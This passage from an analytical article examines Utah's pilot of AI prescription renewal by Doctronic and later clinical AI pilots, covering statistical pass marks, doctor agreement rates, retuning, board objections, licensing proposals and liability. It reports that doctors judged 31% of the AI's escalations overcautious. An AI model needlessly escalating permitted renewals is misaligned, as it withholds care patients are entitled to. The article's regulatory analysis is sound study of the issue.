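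Lowering the upper bound on the rate of serious harm to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a serious harm. A direct test of dangerous cases can reach the same bound with far fewer. Suppose one request in 100 involves a danger that the system should catch. If it catches all 300 simulated dangers in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%, so it would miss a danger in at most about 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. This works only if the simulated dangers resemble the real ones and the estimate of one in 100 is right. Ordinary cases can supply that estimate, so the two kinds of evidence are more useful together.

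### Doctronic's first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Doctronic's own doctors had done the reviewing. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Out of 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

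| AI's decision | First doctor agreed | First doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the AI had gathered enough information to justify the decision.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour because a second doctor looked only at the cases where the first had objected, so second opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also seen some of the renewals that the first had approved, they would probably have questioned a few. The fairer figure for a single independent check is 91%, well below the 99.2% in Doctronic's earlier study of urgent care, though the two studies measured different things.

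Neither result would have met Legion's first pass mark, which allows four disagreements in 250 recommended renewals. At 91% agreement there would be about 22, and at 97% seven or eight. The sample was also small. If the 97% came from 100 renewals, for example, the upper bound on the rate at which both doctors objected would be about 7.6%.

That doesn't necessarily make Doctronic's system worse than a doctor. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But if two doctors disagree on 9% of renewals, a third would have almost no chance of passing Legion's test. A system could then pass only if reviewers were more willing to accept its decisions than a colleague's, or if the state counted only serious disagreements. An authority should measure how often doctors agree with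 each other before it sets a pass mark, and define exactly what counts as a disagreement.

Doctronic also has a commercial interest in the result, and doctors who see a recommendation before they decide may go along with it. It would be better for outside doctors to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The state has begun an independent review, which could use this procedure.

### When the system changes during the count

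Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found some of its escalations overcautious. No clause in the signed agreement restarts the count after such a change. The agreement describes regular updates and training on clinical outcomes as part of the company's monitoring.

About nine of every 100 requests were overcautious escalations. If retuning of this kind led the system to approve all nine, its approvals would rise from 72 to 81, and one approval in nine would be of a kind that the earlier version passed to a doctor. The system might also approve some of the 19 justified escalations. Mistakes are most likely in these borderline cases, and the old count contains no approvals of them.

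Restarting phase 1 after each failure would give a system repeated chances to pass by luck, just as resetting a mileage count after each death would. A system whose disagreement rate stayed at 3% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

After a small change, the company could instead run the old and new versions side by side, as in the scan-screening example. It could have doctors check a set number of renewals that only the new version would approve, before those renewals are issued. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

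Utah has since improved the count by applying it to each group of medicines separately. Under the amended terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group moves to phase 2 once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. The original count of 250 patients covered about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so hundreds of easy allergy renewals could have helped the system qualify to renew blood thinners.

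But the new terms count prescriptions, and one patient may need several. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, says many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If 250 prescriptions in a group came from 125 patients, they would be weaker evidence than 250 from different people, because a misunderstanding about one patient's health could affect all of that patient's renewals.

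The pilot was still in phase 1, with doctors approving every renewal, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it about seven months after it began. The first term ended in October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the office. The office has not recorded an extension or a move to phase 2 in its published answers.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use. They also argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment, because a patient could otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

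The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They promised that phase 2 would begin only after the system had shown consistent safety, and invited the board to examine the data.

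The reply was a good reason not to suspend phase 1, when a doctor could still catch a mistake the AI missed. It was less convincing about phase 2, because Doctronic's agreement set no figure for "consistent safety". The board's experience was most relevant to setting that figure, but the state had not consulted the board beforehand.

The dispute changed the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. Flecainide and the headache drug butalbital are now off the list. The board and the office have set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged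 the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### The October 2026 expansion

In the autumn Utah added three more medical pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that these could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In one, August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and in another, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had started by early October, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

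The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system can diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews the cases daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The system uses photographs and structured questions to choose from treatments the programme has already approved, and it can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin.

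The state says that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one, yet Nolla's first two stages cover only 600 patients, compared with 1,250 in Doctronic's original terms. The smaller number is defensible because a poor choice of acne cream usually does less harm than a mistake with a heart drug. But even if none of the 600 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 200. The narrow scope and short list of treatments are therefore better grounds for confidence than the number of patients.

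Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations in earlier real cases. As with Doctronic, that figure shows little unless we know how often clinicians agree with each other and how bad the rest of the recommendations were. The state now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. Its slides listed about 40 of them.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

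Each of these agreements does most of what a licence does, because it permits a named company to do defined work, with limits, an end date and a power to cancel. Utah describes them as temporary relief from its rules and not as licences or endorsements, but Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human, "whether or not we want to call it that". He and other experts quoted in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) accept that AI may prescribe, but want it to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. Bressman has called for common standards for when an AI system is ready to practise, so that its readiness doesn't depend on terms negotiated with each company.

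Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed more specific licensing requirements in 2026. An AI system would have to score at or above the human median in exams, handle a caseload under supervision, work within a limited scope and renew its licence periodically. Like medical training, the proposal combines assessment of competencies with exposure.

The human median is a higher standard than the pass mark, because half the human candidates score below it and most of those still qualify. A higher standard makes sense for a system that will treat far more patients than one doctor could. But in Bean and colleagues' study, exam scores were a poor guide to how well models helped the public. The exam would mainly screen out systems with poor medical knowledge, so the supervised caseload has to provide most of the evidence.

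A fixed model doesn't learn from its caseload, so the number of cases required should depend on the highest failure rate the authority will accept for each kind of harm. About 3,000 cases without a serious error would be enough to rule out a serious error rate above one in 1,000. The cases should also include enough of each type of patient and drug, since 3,000 renewals of the same blood pressure pill would show little about anything else.

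Another proposal is to model the regulation of medical AI on competency-based medical education. If Doctronic's system were entrusted with work activity by activity, as residents are, it might renew cholesterol drugs with occasional checks while a doctor still approved every blood thinner renewal. Utah's amended rule for groups of medicines already works somewhat like this. The office's slides also list a "digital residency" monitored by the state as one long-term option. It would follow a federal evaluation of the system's training, and the state's licensing division would handle continuing enforcement.

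The analogy with residents has limits. Supervisors who trust a resident with a new task usually know how that person behaves when tired, unsure or wrong, and they expect a call if something looks odd. They cannot assume that an AI system will recognise when a case is beyond its ability, so they need to test separately whether it escalates such cases. Ratings of residents also vary greatly between raters, and an AI system's supervisors would need to show that they judge the same cases alike.

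ABC News reported in July 2026 that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states had introduced bills to formally license AI medical services. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, can waive rules for AI companies. A company could therefore need a demanding licence in one state but be able to negotiate a waiver in another. Common tests would save companies from repeating the same work in each state, and would make it harder for them to start in whichever state requires the weakest evidence.

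### Renewing an AI system's licence

A doctor who renews a licence is the same person with more experience, but an AI system may have changed completely since its last assessment, or may have stayed the same while medical knowledge has advanced. If researchers discover a dangerous interaction between two common drugs, a fixed model that relies on its original training will keep approving the combination.

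A licence renewal should therefore cover both the system and its surroundings. The company would list every change since the last assessment, and the system would be tested on fresh cases, including some based on new guidelines and recent mistakes. The authority would also look at what happened to patients. After a year in wide use, a system may have handled enough cases for the authority to measure harms that the first caseload was far too small to reveal, provided someone has followed the patients up.

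If the authority assesses major updates and requests for new drugs as they arise, it can focus the yearly renewal on gradual changes, such as a different mix of patients or doctors starting to approve everything.

The authority must also be willing to refuse renewal, which is hard once clinics and patients depend on the system. Utah can end an agreement at any time, but that power is more useful if companies keep enough doctors available to take over the work.

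### Accountability, cost and federal law

Opponents of licensing ask whom the authority would punish, since software has no career to lose. Utah requires a licensed doctor's name on each prescription, but the name provides less accountability than it seems to. Doctronic's signed agreement protects a doctor who has not dealt with the patient from certain disciplinary action for merely being the named prescriber.

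Courts have also not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system would be responsible as a doctor normally is, mostly because nobody has asked them to, Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot.

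Licensing can solve part of this problem, because an authority can refuse a licence to any company that won't accept responsibility. Utah now requires companies in its clinical pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to set aside their own funds, and it forbids them from broadly disclaiming liability. Suspending the licence would also cost the company its income from every copy at once. Patients would still have to prove that the system caused their injury, so the company should have to keep its logs and hand them over.

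Cost is a more practical objection. If a doctor needed three minutes to check each renewal, 30,000 cases would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. A large company could afford that for a product with millions of users, but a small company with a tool for a rare disease might not be able to. Assessors could reduce the cost by sharing simulated cases between applicants and by asking for less evidence where a mistake would do little harm. The company should still pay for the reviews but not choose the reviewers.

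Slow licensing can also harm patients. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the drug, and faster renewals would solve only some of those. About three months into the pilot, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had put safety measures first. Until it has such evidence, the estimate supports running the pilot but gives little reason to loosen supervision early.

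A state licence might also not be legally sufficient. States regulate medical practice, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review and, if so, whether it had permission before the pilot began. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission.

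A state licence and federal review could work together. The FDA could assess the product and its claims once for the whole country, and a state could decide which patients the product may treat and how closely doctors must supervise it. Utah maintains, correctly, that its agreements leave the FDA's authority untouched. A company can therefore comply fully with its Utah agreement and still break federal law.
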